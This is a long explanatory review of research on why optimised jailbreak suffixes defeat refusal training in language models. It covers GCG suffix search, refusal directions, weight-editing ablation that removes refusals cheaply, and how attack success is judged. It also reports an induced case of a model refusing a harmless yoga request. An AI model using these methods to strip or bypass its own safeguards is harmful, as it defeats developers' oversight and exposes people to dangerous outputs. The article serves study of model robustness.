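# The geometry of refusal in language models and why gradient-optimised jailbreak suffixes succeed

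## Refusal training, model activations and optimised suffixes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers turn it into a chat model through further training, part of which teaches it to decline requests for harmful material. This learned behaviour is called refusal, and it works well when someone asks for such material directly. In 2023 researchers showed that refusal could fail when a short string of text was added to the same request. The string, called an optimised suffix, was mostly nonsense to a human reader, and a computer search had found it using the model's own gradients. Any input that gets a model past its refusals is called a jailbreak. Researchers have since studied the models' internals to find out why these suffixes work, but they disagree about the reason.

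### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the computation again. Jailbreak experiments often use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so that the same input gives the same answer each time. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole passage is the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

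The network does not produce probabilities directly. It first produces logits, one raw score z for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts them:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always sum to one, so one token's probability can rise only if others fall. No token's probability is ever exactly zero, however low its logit, which matters a good deal for refusal.

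Where do the logits come from? Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It reads it, computes something, and adds the result back. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, with details such as normalisation left out, a layer makes two additions to the vector x of a token:

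x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention part brings in information from earlier in the text, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. The *Primer* takes this view of the architecture from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into logits.

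An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. It can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction is a way of moving. The projection of an activation on a direction measures how far along that direction the point lies. Refusal can have a geometry in this sense. Arditi and colleagues report that chat models stop refusing when a refusal direction is removed from their activations.

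### What refusal training changes

Before safety training, a model imitates its training text, which includes plenty of objectionable material scraped from the internet. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour or on human and automated preferences between answers. In *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) write that these procedures often leave a model with a "refusal mechanism", meaning that it identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

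Refusal training shifts a model's output probabilities so that, after a harmful request, openings like "I'm sorry" become very likely and openings like "Sure" become very unlikely. Arditi and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to each of 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and with no attack in place the models refused nearly all of them. The effect varies between models. On requests from HarmBench, they report that asking plainly succeeded 0% of the time on Llama-2 7B and 7% of the time on Qwen 7B.

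A very unlikely answer is still possible, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, and fine-tuning does not obviously delete what the model learned before. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the suffix attack, cites an earlier conjecture by Wolf and colleagues that any training which weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it will leave the model open to adversarial prompts. The paper describes its results as consistent with the conjecture but does not claim that they prove it.

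### Negative log-likelihood and two kinds of gradient

To search for a jailbreak, or to study one, researchers need a number for how unlikely a given text is. The usual choice is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, write it as

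NLL(x, y) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Take an invented case. After a harmful request, a chat model gives the opening "Sure", comma, "here" the token probabilities 0.001, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.0004. The NLL, in natural logarithms, is 6.91 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 7.82. A refusal of three tokens with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 has an NLL of only 0.38. Almost the whole cost of the compliant opening sits on its first token. If something raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.001 to 0.5 and left the other two alone, the NLL would drop from 7.82 to 1.61. (The sum grows with the length of the text, so comparing texts of different lengths calls for an average per token.)

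A loss is a quantity that someone wants to make small. Its gradient is a list of the rates at which the loss changes as each number in a chosen set changes.

In ordinary training they are the weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. Developers nudge the weights down the slope, and the model that results is a different model for every later input. A gradient with respect to an activation treats the weights as constants. It concerns a vector that exists only while the model processes one particular text, and it has one slope per entry of that vector. Write h for the activation, L for the loss and δ for a small movement. Then

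L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + ∇ₕL · δ

Suppose the activation had only two entries and the gradient of the loss were (3, −4). A step of length 0.01 in the direction (−0.6, 0.8) would lower the loss by about 0.05, while a step of the same length in the direction (0.8, 0.6) would barely change it. Steepness here therefore means the change in a stated loss per unit of movement in a stated direction. The approximation holds only for small steps. After a long step, the loss can be quite different from the value estimated from the gradient.

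Gu and colleagues use this second kind of gradient, computing it at a single layer and perturbing the activation there without changing the weights. Mazeika and colleagues' defensive training method illustrates the difference. It first edits the prompt, with the weights fixed, to make a harmful opening more likely, then holds the prompt fixed and updates the weights to make that opening less likely.

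### The suffix attack of 2023

In Zou and colleagues' attack, the attacker leaves the user's harmful request unchanged and can only add tokens after it. The loss measures only the negative log-likelihood of a target opening to the answer, a short phrase in which the model agrees and restates the request, such as "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user wanted. Zou and colleagues hoped that a model that had begun to comply would continue, and they describe this as switching into a kind of "mode".

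The search targets only the opening of a harmful answer because a full answer would tie the suffix to one request and to one of many possible wordings, and the suffix was meant to work on many requests. Targeting only the first word would be too little, since a suffix could make "Sure" likely by changing the subject and asking for a joke, which would lower the loss without producing a harmful answer. Restating the request in the target opening keeps the model on the topic.

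Finding a suffix that minimises the loss is hard because tokens are discrete, so gradient descent cannot move gradually from one token to another. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) therefore uses gradients with respect to the suffix tokens only to shortlist promising replacements. It then runs the model on a sample of prompts that each have one token swapped, computes the exact loss for each, keeps the best and repeats the process. To find a suffix that works on several requests, it adds up their losses.

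The main success rates were 100% on Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, and 88% on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each rate is for a single suffix tested on the 25 requests used in the search, so 88% is 22 requests. The more impressive finding is that the rates were still 98% and 84% on 100 requests that the search had not used. Surprisingly, optimising a separate suffix for each request did worse on Llama-2, at 56%. Suffixes found on open models also worked on closed ones, but very unevenly. When a request counted as a success if any of several suffixes worked, the rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

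The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are not estimates of how well the same attack would work on a 2026 chat model.

### Judging success

GCG's success rate is hard to pin down even for one old model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Mazeika and colleagues reported 31.8%, while Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reported 4.2% based on their own human labels. Neither figure refutes the 2023 paper. The requests and the judges differed, and Wan and colleagues ran a much lighter search. The choice of judge has a larger effect than one might expect.

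The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered. The simplest judge searches the answer for a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. A classifier judge is a model fine-tuned to label answers. The one in HarmBench counts an answer if the model did what the request asked or clearly tried to, so malware with a bug in it still counts, and a lack of competence isn't mistaken for unwillingness. A model judge is a general chat model, such as GPT-4o, that is instructed to grade answers with a verdict or a score.

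Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, with a suffix attached, and the model replies, "Sure, here is how to open the door. Step one is the door. Step two is the door of the door." Phrase matching records a success because it finds no apology. A classifier or model judge that checks for a real attempt at the task should record a failure, since the answer contains nothing usable. A suffix search can easily produce answers like this because its loss covers only the agreeable opening.

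Phrase matching can also misclassify harmful answers as refusals. The list that Wan and colleagues took from the 2023 attack includes "never" and "is not", so a detailed and dangerous answer containing "never" is counted as a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens generated could shift phrase-matching rates by up to 30%, presumably because a longer answer has more chances to contain a listed phrase.

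Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, measured the success rate of their attacks on two small models by phrase matching and by using GPT-4o as a judge. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the rate was 93.3% by phrase matching and 62.6% by GPT-4o. On Llama-3.2-1B it was 68.7% and 39.9%. For the larger GPT-OSS-20B they used only GPT-4o, because the model's visible reasoning rarely contains the stock apologies that phrase matching detects, and the rate was 4.0%.

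Success rates still depend on which judge replaces the phrase list. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers to GCG prompts, 48 of which a human annotator had labelled as successes. Phrase matching missed 7 of the 48 and added 27 that the annotator had rejected, so about 40% of the successes it counted were false by the annotator's labels. The HarmBench classifier added only 6 but missed 21. A GPT-4o judge with written criteria and a yes-or-no verdict matched the annotator most closely. With a judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 cut the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Two of the judges disagreed about whether Llama-2 or Llama-3 was easier to attack. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels come from a single annotator and are more a reference point than the truth.

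Large differences between attacks persist across judges. Under all eight judges, removing the refusal direction from the activations broke more refusals than the suffixes did, by at least 58 percentage points. A five-point gap between two attacks is much less reliable, particularly if the papers used different judges.

### The puzzle

None of this explains why the attack works. Human-written jailbreaks usually include something that might confuse the model, such as a fictional frame or a false claim of authority. An optimised suffix contains no argument. Zou and colleagues found readable fragments in some of their strings, one of which was close to a plain-English request for the target opening, but others had no such structure. The suffix leaves the wording of the request unchanged, yet the model answers a request it would have refused without the suffix.

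GCG makes a particular compliant opening more likely, rather than making a refusal less likely. The difference matters because lowering the probability of a refusal may only make gibberish more likely. Gu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry inside the model. Disturbances computed from the text of a harmful answer broke more refusals than disturbances computed to make the text of a refusal less likely. Why does a meaningless string undo trained behaviour, and why does using the text of a harmful answer work better than using the text of a refusal?

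## How refusal is represented: one direction or several

In the simplest case, a chat model represents refusal as a single direction in its activation space. The model refuses when an activation lies far along that direction and answers when it doesn't. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that behaves roughly like this in each of the 13 chat models they studied. Other groups have since found further directions that affect refusal, and a separate one that tracks whether a request is harmful.

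### Difference-in-means

Arditi and colleagues used difference-in-means, a method that needs two lists of requests and no gradients. They took 128 harmful requests from four existing collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. Each request goes inside a chat template, whose special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The same template tokens follow every request, directly before the model's answer, so any difference between their activations must come from the request.

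The researchers ran the model on every request and recorded the activation at each layer for each of these tokens. For one layer and one token position, write μ for the average activation over the harmful requests and ν for the average over the harmless ones. The candidate direction is the difference, which they then scaled to length one:

r = μ − ν

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

Each combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens would have 160 candidates. They kept one per model. To choose it, they used 32 further requests of each kind to check how well removing the candidate stopped refusals, how well adding it caused them, and how little it changed the model's other behaviour.

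Directional ablation removes an activation's component along the direction:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

They applied this at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could write the direction back into the residual stream. Activation addition is a lighter intervention, which they made only at the layer that r came from, though again at every token:

x′ = x + r

Addition uses r at its full length, so the push is as large as the gap between the two averages.

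In a two-dimensional example, two harmful requests have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones have activations (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2). Their difference r is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful request at (6, 7) has a projection onto r̂ of 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 7 = 9.2. Ablation subtracts 9.2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.48, −0.36), whose projection is zero. Adding r to the harmless request at (3, 1) moves it to (6, 5) and raises its projection from 2.6 to 7.6, close to the harmful average of 7.8.

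Ablation sends both averages to the same point, (0.32, −0.24), because the only difference between them lay along r. The individual requests still differ from one another. (Two dimensions make the operation look more drastic than it is. In a model whose activations have 5,120 entries, ablation leaves 5,119 dimensions untouched.)

### Results over 13 models

To test ablation, Arditi and colleagues reran their 100 harmful requests from the public collection JailbreakBench. They scored the answers by checking for refusal phrases and by using Llama Guard 2, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Across the 13 models, ablation lowered refusal rates and produced unsafe answers. Addition raised refusal rates on 100 harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

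Someone who holds a model's weights can make the ablation permanent by replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, so that no part of the network can produce the direction. This is mathematically equivalent to ablating at run time, and for a model with 70 billion parameters it cost less than $5 of computing. The researchers ran the edited models on 159 HarmBench requests and compared their success rates with published rates for GCG suffixes optimised separately for each request.

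| Model | Ablation, default system prompt | Ablation, no system prompt | GCG, one suffix per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | not reported |

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. With their default system prompts, Llama-2 kept most of its resistance after the direction was removed, while Qwen kept almost none. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording alone did not explain the difference. So even in the original paper, removing one direction controlled refusal well in some settings and poorly in others.

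The edit did little other damage. In the largest model from each of the five families, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by −1.4 to +0.1 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, on which all five models' scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

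Arditi and colleagues call their work more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to extract the direction. They also say that the name "refusal direction" describes the effect of intervening on the direction, and that it might actually represent harm or danger, or something with no simple name.

### Controlling refusal with one direction does not make it one-dimensional

"One direction suffices to control refusal" means that there is a direction whose removal stops refusals and whose addition causes them. "Refusal is one-dimensional" is a much stronger claim. It means that only an activation's position along that direction affects whether the model refuses. Showing that one direction suffices doesn't establish this, because other directions could also affect refusal.

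Suppose a model refuses only when two separate quantities, x₁ and x₂, are both above 1, and a harmful request puts the activation at (3, 3). Ablating x₁ gives (0, 3) and ablating x₂ gives (3, 0), and either one stops the refusal. A successful ablation is therefore evidence that a direction controls refusal, but almost no evidence about how many such directions there are. To find that out, researchers have to look for other directions whose ablation also stops the refusal.

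### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for such directions. Their method starts from a random vector and adjusts it to reduce three losses, keeping the model's weights fixed. The first is the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer to a harmful request while the vector's direction is ablated. The second is the negative log-likelihood of a refusal to a harmless request while the vector is added. The third penalises any change that ablation makes to the model's answers to harmless requests. The same model generated the target answers while the difference-in-means direction was ablated or added.

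Even when used to find a single direction, this search does somewhat better than difference-in-means. Ablating the optimised direction suppressed refusals about as well, with smaller side effects. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA accuracy from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it to 51.4.

Wollschläger and colleagues then optimised several perpendicular vectors together and required every mixture of them to work:

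r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero

These mixtures fill a cone that widens from the origin, which they call a concept cone. The weights cannot be negative because subtracting a vector would reduce refusal while the others increased it. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each in turn. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. But as the number of dimensions rose, the weakest directions in the cone became much less effective, especially in the smaller Qwen models. On Gemma 2 2B, the benefit stopped growing at four dimensions.

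A cone can exist even when refusal depends on one number, so finding one doesn't show that these models have four or five refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 6, and a harmful request sits at (5, 5), with a sum of 10. Ablating x₁ leaves (0, 5), with a sum of 5, and the model answers. Ablating x₂ does the same, and so does ablating any mixture of the two with non-negative weights. The model refuses a harmless request at (1, 1) if someone adds 5 along either axis or any such mixture. The two perpendicular axes and their mixtures therefore form a two-dimensional cone of directions that all control refusal, even though the decision depends only on the sum. Each axis works because it partly overlaps with the direction (1, 1).

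### Representational independence

Perpendicular directions can also interfere with each other through later layers. Removing a direction at one layer leaves the projection on any perpendicular direction unchanged at that layer, but the next layers are nonlinear and compute their outputs from whatever remains. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one weakened the other's presence in later layers, so the two were not independent.

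They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way: it is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions a and b are representationally independent if, at every layer under study,

cos(x, a) = cos(x after ablating b, a)

cos(x, b) = cos(x after ablating a, b)

Two directions are independent in this sense if ablating one does not change how strongly the other appears in the activations. The researchers repeated the search with a penalty for violating this condition, requiring each new direction to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and all the earlier ones. They found several that broke refusals far more often than random vectors did, although each tended to be weaker than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together broke more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better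 than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

This is good evidence against the claim that only the difference-in-means direction matters, since a direction that barely affects it can still break refusals. It is weaker evidence for fully separate mechanisms. Two directions might have no effect on each other in any layer and still contribute to the same final score, as x₁ and x₂ do in the toy model, in which case removing more of them would also break more refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised all their directions on the same target answers, which may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms. The directions do at least respond to ordinary input, since a suffix search could lower the activation along the first one.

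### Several related directions

If one direction controls refusal well, removing more directions should add little. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SOM Directions Are Better than One* using a self-organising map, a grid of points that an algorithm fits to data. At each step, the algorithm picks a data point and moves the nearest grid point and its neighbours on the grid slightly towards it, so the grid gradually spreads out over the data. With only one grid point, the procedure settles near the average of the data, so subtracting the average for harmless prompts gives the difference-in-means direction.

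They fitted a four-by-four grid to the activations for 4,000 harmful requests and subtracted the average activation for 6,000 harmless requests from each grid point, which gave 16 candidate directions. They then searched for two to seven of these directions to ablate together, using the success rate on validation requests, as measured by the HarmBench classifier. The results below are for 159 other HarmBench requests, with each model's default system prompt. The middle column shows results for one direction found with Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient method.

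| Model | Difference-in-means direction | One gradient-found direction | Best set of two to seven directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.1% | 32.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 83.0% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 45.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0% | 76.1% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 91.8% | 96.3% |

The sets of directions did best on every model, but the reason seems to vary. On Gemma 2 9B, a better single direction accounted for nearly all of the improvement over difference-in-means, which suggests that the difference-in-means direction was a poor choice. On Llama-2 7B, neither single direction had a useful effect, but two directions overcame 7.5% of refusals, four overcame 45.9% and seven overcame 59.1%. This steady rise is the paper's strongest evidence that refusal in some models spans several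 dimensions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single direction. Piras and colleagues searched over 128 or 512 combinations, using the same judge that scored the final test. By contrast, they computed the difference-in-means direction from averages and chose only the layer. They also got 0.0% on Llama-2 7B, where Arditi and colleagues had reported 22.6%, and say they could not reproduce the higher figure.

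The directions that Piras and colleagues found are mostly not perpendicular, and many are moderately or strongly similar to each other and to the difference-in-means direction. They therefore think of refusal as a curved region that many related directions describe together. They argue that a search limited to perpendicular directions, like the one for concept cones, may discard useful ones. Both groups agree that more than one direction affects refusal, but they disagree about the shape these directions form.

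### Directions that appear during safety fine-tuning

The methods so far begin with a finished model, whereas Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared one model before and after extra safety training. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model to refuse requests disguised by various jailbreak methods. Its average harmfulness score on such requests fell from 0.65 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. At each layer, they fitted the linear map Wx + b that best predicted the new activation from the old one. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I. They then decomposed W − I into perpendicular directions and ranked them by how much of the change each explained.

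The first, called the dominant direction, predicted in later layers whether the model would refuse. Removing it at layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. The smaller directions had narrower roles. At layer 14, one responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and counteracted the dominant direction in later layers. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and pushed slightly towards refusal.

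In the most informative test, Pan and colleagues removed the sixth direction at layer 14, which responded to prompts in the style of PAIR. In this attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the request, often as an imaginary scenario that tells the target model to begin with a cheerful agreement. After the removal, the target model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused the other kinds of attack, which would not happen if a single direction controlled all refusals.

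This is consistent with one direction controlling refusal if the smaller directions mostly act as inputs to the dominant one. Many features could feed into a single signal that later layers use, so removing the signal would stop all refusals, while removing one feature would stop only some. Pan and colleagues found that suppressing most of the smaller directions moved activations along the dominant one and lowered the refusal rate. However, the study covers only one model, and its method detects only what the extra training changed, so it might miss features the model already had, such as a representation of toxic content.

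### Different kinds of refusal

Chat models decline many requests that are not dangerous. A user may ask about an image the model cannot see, ask what the model ate for breakfast, or leave out information needed for an answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 sets of prompts covering safety, missing abilities, unclear requests and harmless requests that sound harmful. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each set in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

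The directions were clearly different. On Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions from safety-related sets were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or unclear requests.

Joad and colleagues found that adding any of 11 different directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused. They used 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. On Gemma, adding any one of the directions raised refusals to 92–100% of the first group and 93–100% of the second. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. A direction from prompts that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, and a direction from incomplete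 requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all work as one control for whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how it refuses.

When a model refuses nearly everything, directions have little room to differ, so the results at lower strengths are more useful. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together there too. One exception was the direction from incomplete requests on Qwen 7B, which had practically no effect, leaving refusal rates at 50% and 47%.

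Ablation separated the directions much more. On Gemma, no direction from a single set removed more than 14.1% of the refusals in a pool of harmful prompts, but a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets removed 81.1%. The mixed direction removed 69.5% on Llama 3 8B, where the best single set managed 39.1%, and 87.1% on Qwen, where the best managed 73.5%. One direction can therefore do most of the work if the examples behind it are varied enough. (The paper also states that ablating a safety direction makes refusals of the safety kind collapse. This is hard to square with its own figure of 1.8% for the main safety direction on Gemma.)

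To see what the 11 directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Gemma and Llama. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, where each feature has its own direction. For each prompt set, they looked for features that were active much more often when the model refused a harmful prompt than when it answered a benign one. Some of these features recurred across the sets, but more of them appeared in only one or two, including features linked to legal disclaimers. Directions computed from activations rebuilt from the top features had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original directions. On this account, two refusal directions can differ considerably because they mix shared and specialised features in different proportions.

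### What the direction measures

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests, which the models nearly always refused, with harmless requests, which the models nearly always answered. The average difference between the two groups could therefore represent harm, refusal or both.

The direction could also represent grammar, which an informal experiment posted on a forum suggests may matter more than danger. The experiment took a direction from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course" in nine models of up to 8 billion parameters, then measured the projections onto it of 20 sets of sentences that varied in both topic and grammatical form. Whether a sentence was a command or a statement affected the projection about eight times as much as whether its topic was harmful. Grammar is unlikely to explain the original refusal direction, though, because both lists used to derive it consisted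 of instructions. The forum experiment also averaged activations over whole sentences instead of reading them at the template tokens, and it measured projections without testing what made a model refuse. Its results are a good reason to match the grammar of harmful and harmless examples, but they support little beyond that.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They read the activations of three chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the template that follows it. Without the template tokens, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2 7B, from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% on Llama-3 8B.

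At each place they computed two reference points, the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and the average for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored the mismatched cases by which average was closer:

s(h) = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of answered harmless)

At the end of the request, the harmful requests that the model went on to answer had mostly positive scores, like other harmful requests, and the harmless requests that it went on to refuse looked like other harmless ones. At the end of the template, the activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse, although in Llama-2 this appeared only in the later layers. So a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. The harmful requests it answers do not appear to be just milder ones, because milder requests should have looked more like harmless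 ones at the end of the request.

Zhao and colleagues use difference-in-means at the end of the request to find what they call a harmfulness direction. Adding it can also make a model refuse, so refusals alone cannot distinguish it from the refusal direction. To separate the two, they took harmless requests, such as one about how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally answers "No". It answered "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction. The change to "Certainly" is convincing, but the unchanged "No" is harder to interpret because it is both the correct answer to the question and a natural way to begin a refusal.

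The format of a prompt can also weaken the refusal signal even when the hazardous subject stays the same. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found this effect in Llama-3.1 8B, and much less clearly in Qwen3 8B, when they asked for only the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions changed its behaviour but had little effect on its internal representation of harm. They also found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

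## The view that safety training makes harmful completions a steep direction

A refusal direction shows which way to move an activation so that a model stops refusing, but not how sharply the model reacts or whether safety training made the reaction sharper. Gu and colleagues proposed in June 2025 that safety training does sharpen the reaction. Safety training makes harmful text very unlikely, giving it a high negative log-likelihood (NLL). In their view, this makes the gradient of the NLL particularly strong, and so a good guide back to the behaviour that training suppressed.

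This view rests on the argument that safety training is shallow. Gu and colleagues think it changes which answers a model gives but leaves most of the internal representations as they were, so the harmful behaviour remains and a disturbance can bring it out. They add that training pushes specifically against harmful text, which should make the loss steeper around a harmful answer than around a refusal. If they are right, training harder against harmful answers also makes the gradient point more clearly towards them.

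This view is partly true, but the true part follows from the definition of the NLL and would apply to any unlikely text. Experiments so far have established little beyond that.

### Random and gradient-based perturbations

Gu and colleagues disturbed the activations of open models while the models wrote their answers. In the simplest version, they added random noise at one layer and repeated the test for every layer. They used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with the suffix attack, and had another language model, QwQ-32B, judge the answers.

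Their noise is exactly as long as the activation it disturbs, so it is hard to accept their description of the disturbances as small. They rescale the noise so that its entries have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation's entries, and any vector with n entries, mean μ and standard deviation σ has length √(n(μ² + σ²)).

In the gradient version, they replaced the noise with the gradient of the NLL of a short harmful opening and rescaled it in the same way. They compared the two versions on two chat models and on their base models, which lack the chat training. The table gives success rates at the most vulnerable layer and the share of requests for which at least one layer worked.

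| Model | Best layer, random | Best layer, gradient | Any layer, random | Any layer, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 55% | 73% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 69% | 64% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |

The "any layer" figures are close to 100% partly because each request gets 28 or 32 attempts. If every layer worked 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of 28 would work about 95% of the time. Gu and colleagues found that many layers broke the same requests, so the layers are not in fact independent. The best-layer figures are more informative, and they support the view, because the gradient helped the chat models more than their base versions. For Qwen, it raised the chat model's figure by 29 points and the base model's by 18. For Llama, it raised the chat model's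 figure by 41 points and lowered the base model's by 5.

The main results exaggerate the difference between the two Llama models because of the random seed used. Gu and colleagues reran the random test on both models with three seeds. On the chat model, the best-layer rates were 42%, 56% and 65%, and the seed used for the main results gave the lowest. On the base model, that seed gave the highest. Measured against the three-seed averages of 54% for the chat model and 60% for the base model, the gradient's advantage is 28 points and 4 points respectively. The advantage is still larger on the chat model, but the evidence comes from only two pairs of models, and the judge, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 answers.

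A bigger problem with using these results to support steepness is that the attack never uses the size of the gradient. The published formula keeps only the sign of each entry, and the rescaling then makes every disturbance as long as the activation, so a gradient a thousand times larger would produce the same disturbance. Any advantage the gradient has over noise must therefore come from its direction.

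Even the direction of the step is uncertain. The formula adds the gradient of the harmful text's NLL to the activation, but a short step in that direction makes the text less likely, so the attack would need to subtract the gradient to make it more likely. The plus sign may be an error in the write-up. Alternatively, the steps may be so long that the slope at the starting point doesn't predict their effect, in which case the attack's success is little evidence about slopes.

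Gu and colleagues also report that both kinds of disturbance raised the NLL of the model's original safe answer, and that the gradient disturbance raised it more. This is weak evidence that the gradient leads towards suppressed behaviour, because a disturbance that made the model produce gibberish would also raise the NLL.

### A model with two outcomes

A simple calculation gives a good idea of how much of the strong gradient would appear without any special geometry. It uses only the definition of the NLL and basic calculus, and does not come from Gu and colleagues or any other paper.

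Suppose a model can do only two things after a harmful request, comply or refuse. Let d be the log-odds of complying, which is the logarithm of the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing. The probability of complying is then the sigmoid of d:

s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The NLL of complying is −log s, and the NLL of refusing is −log(1 − s). Both depend on the activation only through d, so their gradients with respect to the activation are

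∇(NLL of complying) = −(1 − s) ∇d

∇(NLL of refusing) = s ∇d

When d = −7, the model complies about once in 1,100 attempts. The factor 1 − s is 0.999 and s is 0.00091, so the harmful text's gradient is about 1,097 times as large as the refusal's. This seems to support the view strongly.

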